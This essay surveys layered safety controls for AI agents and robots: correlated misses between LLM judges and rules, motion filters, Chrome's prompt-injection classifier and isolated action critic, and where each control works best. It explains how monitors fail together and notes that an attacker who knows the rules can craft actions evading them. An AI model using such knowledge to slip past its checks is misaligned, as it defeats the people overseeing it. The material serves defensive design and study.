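Suppose a perception-side control misses 20% of hazards and a decision-side control misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the case for layered defences relies on this multiplication, and that it requires independent failures.

Now suppose both controls depend on one camera, and a camera fault makes both miss in 10% of cases. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but each now includes the shared 10%.

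1. During the fault, both controls miss every hazard, which accounts for 10% of all cases.
2. In the other 90% of cases, the perception-side control misses 0.10 / 0.90 = 11.1% and the decision-side control misses 0.20 / 0.90 = 22.2%.
3. Both miss in 0.90 × 0.111 × 0.222 = 2.2% of all cases.
4. The pair therefore misses 10% + 2.2% = 12.2%.

The fault doubles the joint miss rate, but an engineer who tested each control alone would still measure 20% and 30%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

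joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the camera example, ρ is about 0.34. The formula assumes that both controls receive the same input. If software paints a flame out of the image and a judge then inspects the edited version, the edit can cause the judge's miss.

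False positives accumulate because either control can block a safe request. If two controls independently block 5% and 10% of safe requests, together they block 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. If the second control also blocks every safe request that the first one does, together they block only 10%. Overlap therefore reduces false positives, but it also makes detection worse.

Wang and colleagues tested their household guardrails only one at a time. If their errors were independent, using Llama Guard on the request and AgentSpec on the actions would miss about 32% of attacks, compared with 40% for Llama Guard alone. The combination would also wrongly block about 6% of safe requests.

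Such estimates can be badly wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards on a small, older chat model. They estimated from the separate results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it.

### A combination measured against its parts

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions. Of these, 560 were actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database.

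| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang also calculated how many independent layers would produce each joint miss rate. When a request for human review counted as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

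The judges overlap partly because some cases are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in ordinary software decades ago. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

The result for rules is encouraging but limited. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data could not show that they were independent. The rules missed 53% of cloud-computing actions, which the default rules did not target. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted to the controls, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

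A layer's own score was also a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but they caught nothing that a team of three judges had missed.

### Making the controls fail differently

Separate sensors can keep one camera fault from affecting both the policy and the motion filter. A filter with its own depth camera can still measure a vase when the policy's colour camera fails. The filter must also receive the unedited scene, or the edit that hides the vase from the policy will hide it from the filter too.

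KNOWS, the attention-based filter from Park and colleagues, depends more on the policy. If the policy's attention is on the wrong object, the filter may exempt that object from avoidance just as the arm reaches for it.

On a screen, engineers can keep the checker away from the page that might deceive it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google combines this kind of isolation with other safeguards:

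| Safeguard | What it does | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Site limits | Hide content from unrelated sites and restrict where the agent can click or type | Both |
| Injection classifier | Scans each page for hostile instructions | Perception |
| User Alignment Critic | Approves or rejects each action using only metadata about it | Decision |
| Address check | Restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones | Decision |
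| User confirmation | Asks before the agent opens a banking site, signs in, pays or sends a message | Decision |

The critic is a separate model that never receives the page's unfiltered content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The page can still influence which action the planner proposes, and a harmful action may look reasonable from its metadata. Google built both the planner and the critic on Gemini, so they may also make the same mistakes. The address check and the fixed list of sensitive sites are less likely to fail in the same way.

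Google's first version of the site limits tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker explains the design but reports no attack success rates, so readers can't tell from this account how much each layer contributes.

### Separate modules or safety built into the policy?

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that every plan and command should pass through a guardrail before it reaches the motors, and that the guardrail should share no parameters or training objective with the model it checks. One gate would judge the meaning of a plan, and another would enforce physical limits on each motion.

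Proponents of a separate safety module argue mainly that a policy trained to be safe can still fail in an unfamiliar situation, and then nothing checks its decision before the motors act on it. Training data also rarely include catastrophes. Engineers can test and update a separate module when the rules change, without retraining the whole robot.

Kim and colleagues support this with worked examples, not an experiment. Tests of individual modules provide better evidence. Agarwal, for example, used a filter to reduce a physical robot arm's contact with hazards without retraining its policy. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails that correct risky actions and can work with any model. In simulations, they steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance.

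The argument for building safety into the policy is that SafeVLA and refusal training greatly reduce harm without slowing the robot with an extra check. The separate filter in *VLPSA* improved collision avoidance in every case but hindered some tasks, and the paper suggests bringing safety into the learned system earlier.

Supporters of modules can reply that these policies still caused harm and had nothing to block the next violation. But a separate module may not be independent, as supporters of built-in safety can argue. Kim and colleagues concede that guardrails based on large pretrained models may share training data, and therefore failures, with the models they check. Yang's results for pairs of judges make this a serious objection.

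*CBF-RL* (2025) tested the two approaches in simulation by training agents with a safety filter, a safety reward, both, or neither, then running them with and without the filter. Agents trained with the filter alone performed well while it was active but markedly worse without it. They had apparently come to depend on the filter, so its failure would remove both layers of protection. Agents trained with both the filter and the reward performed consistently well.

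This favours training the policy for safety and keeping a separate module, as long as engineers also test the policy with the module switched off.

### When layers work against each other

Suppose software erases a vase from the policy's image, while a motion filter with its own camera still prevents the arm from hitting it. The policy keeps commanding a straight path through the vase. The filter removes the forward motion each time, so the arm stops in front of the vase and stays there.

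This conflict is a prediction, since no published test appears to have combined the two controls in this way. But researchers have seen filters disrupt policies that could see the obstacle, as when AEGIS pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem on a physical arm with an obstacle in its usual path.

Their remedy was to replace some ordinary demonstrations with ones that reached the goal by curved or shifted paths, keeping the total number the same. With the filter active, this raised the share of attempts that succeeded safely from 0% to as much as 90%. The reasoning starts from an inequality:

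d(p′, q) ≤ (1 − β)d(p₀, q) + βd(pᵥ, q)

Here q is the mix of situations the robot meets with the filter on. The ordinary demonstrations cover the mix p₀, the varied ones cover pᵥ, and the combined set p′ contains a share β of varied ones. The distance d measures how much two mixes differ. If pᵥ is closer to q than p₀ is, adding any share of varied demonstrations brings the combined mix p′ closer to q. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task.

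A filter can also use waypoints to guide the arm past an obstacle and back to its original path, as in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026). On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes completed without a collision rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7% with the waypoints. That difference could be due to chance, since each task had only ten episodes. The rate rose from 41.3% to 55.0% on the grocery tasks but fell from 73.8% to 67.5% on another set.

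Two cautious layers can also create a new danger. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan check that forbids hot objects near children might freeze the robot while it holds the pan. In their proposed design, which they have not tested, the plan check instead increases the distance the motion filter must keep from the child, such as from 0.3 m to 1 m. The robot may continue if the filter can maintain that distance.

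Handing over control mid-task is another risk. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra could call a trained robot policy in simulation. The combination completed more tasks than the agent alone, but the agent often failed to maintain the grip when it took back control, and objects fell more often. A guardrail that takes over from a policy could cause the same problem.

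### Where to place the control for each kind of harm

The evidence suggests a different starting point for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A motion filter with its own sensors | Training on varied paths |
| Forbidden use of an object | A check on the instruction, scene and proposed action | Fixed rules for known dangers, and refusal training |
| Private information on a screen | Hiding whatever the task doesn't require | Limits on where the agent can send data |
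| Hostile content on a screen | Keeping outsiders' content away from the planner | An isolated action checker and fixed limits on actions |

Filtering the robot's actions is a better way to prevent collisions than hiding the obstacle from the policy, because a filter can enforce a minimum distance whatever action the policy outputs. Varied training helps the policy finish the task after the filter corrects an action.

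Whether a use is forbidden depends on the object and the intended action, so the check has to identify both. Hiding the object is less reliable because some policies reach for it anyway. Refusal training adds a second layer, but it may miss the same hazards the checker does.

The strongest case for perception-side control is private information, because an agent can't reveal what it never received. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate zone with its own private data, and points out that data sent to an outside model provider leaves the user's control. Checking the agent's later actions can't prevent that transfer. If the task requires the private data, the main protection is limiting where the agent can type or send it.

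A decision-side control can prevent harm from hostile content that hiding misses. If a mask leaves a hostile pop-up visible, a fixed limit on sites and payments can still block the harmful action, even when the page has led the planner to treat that action as part of the task.
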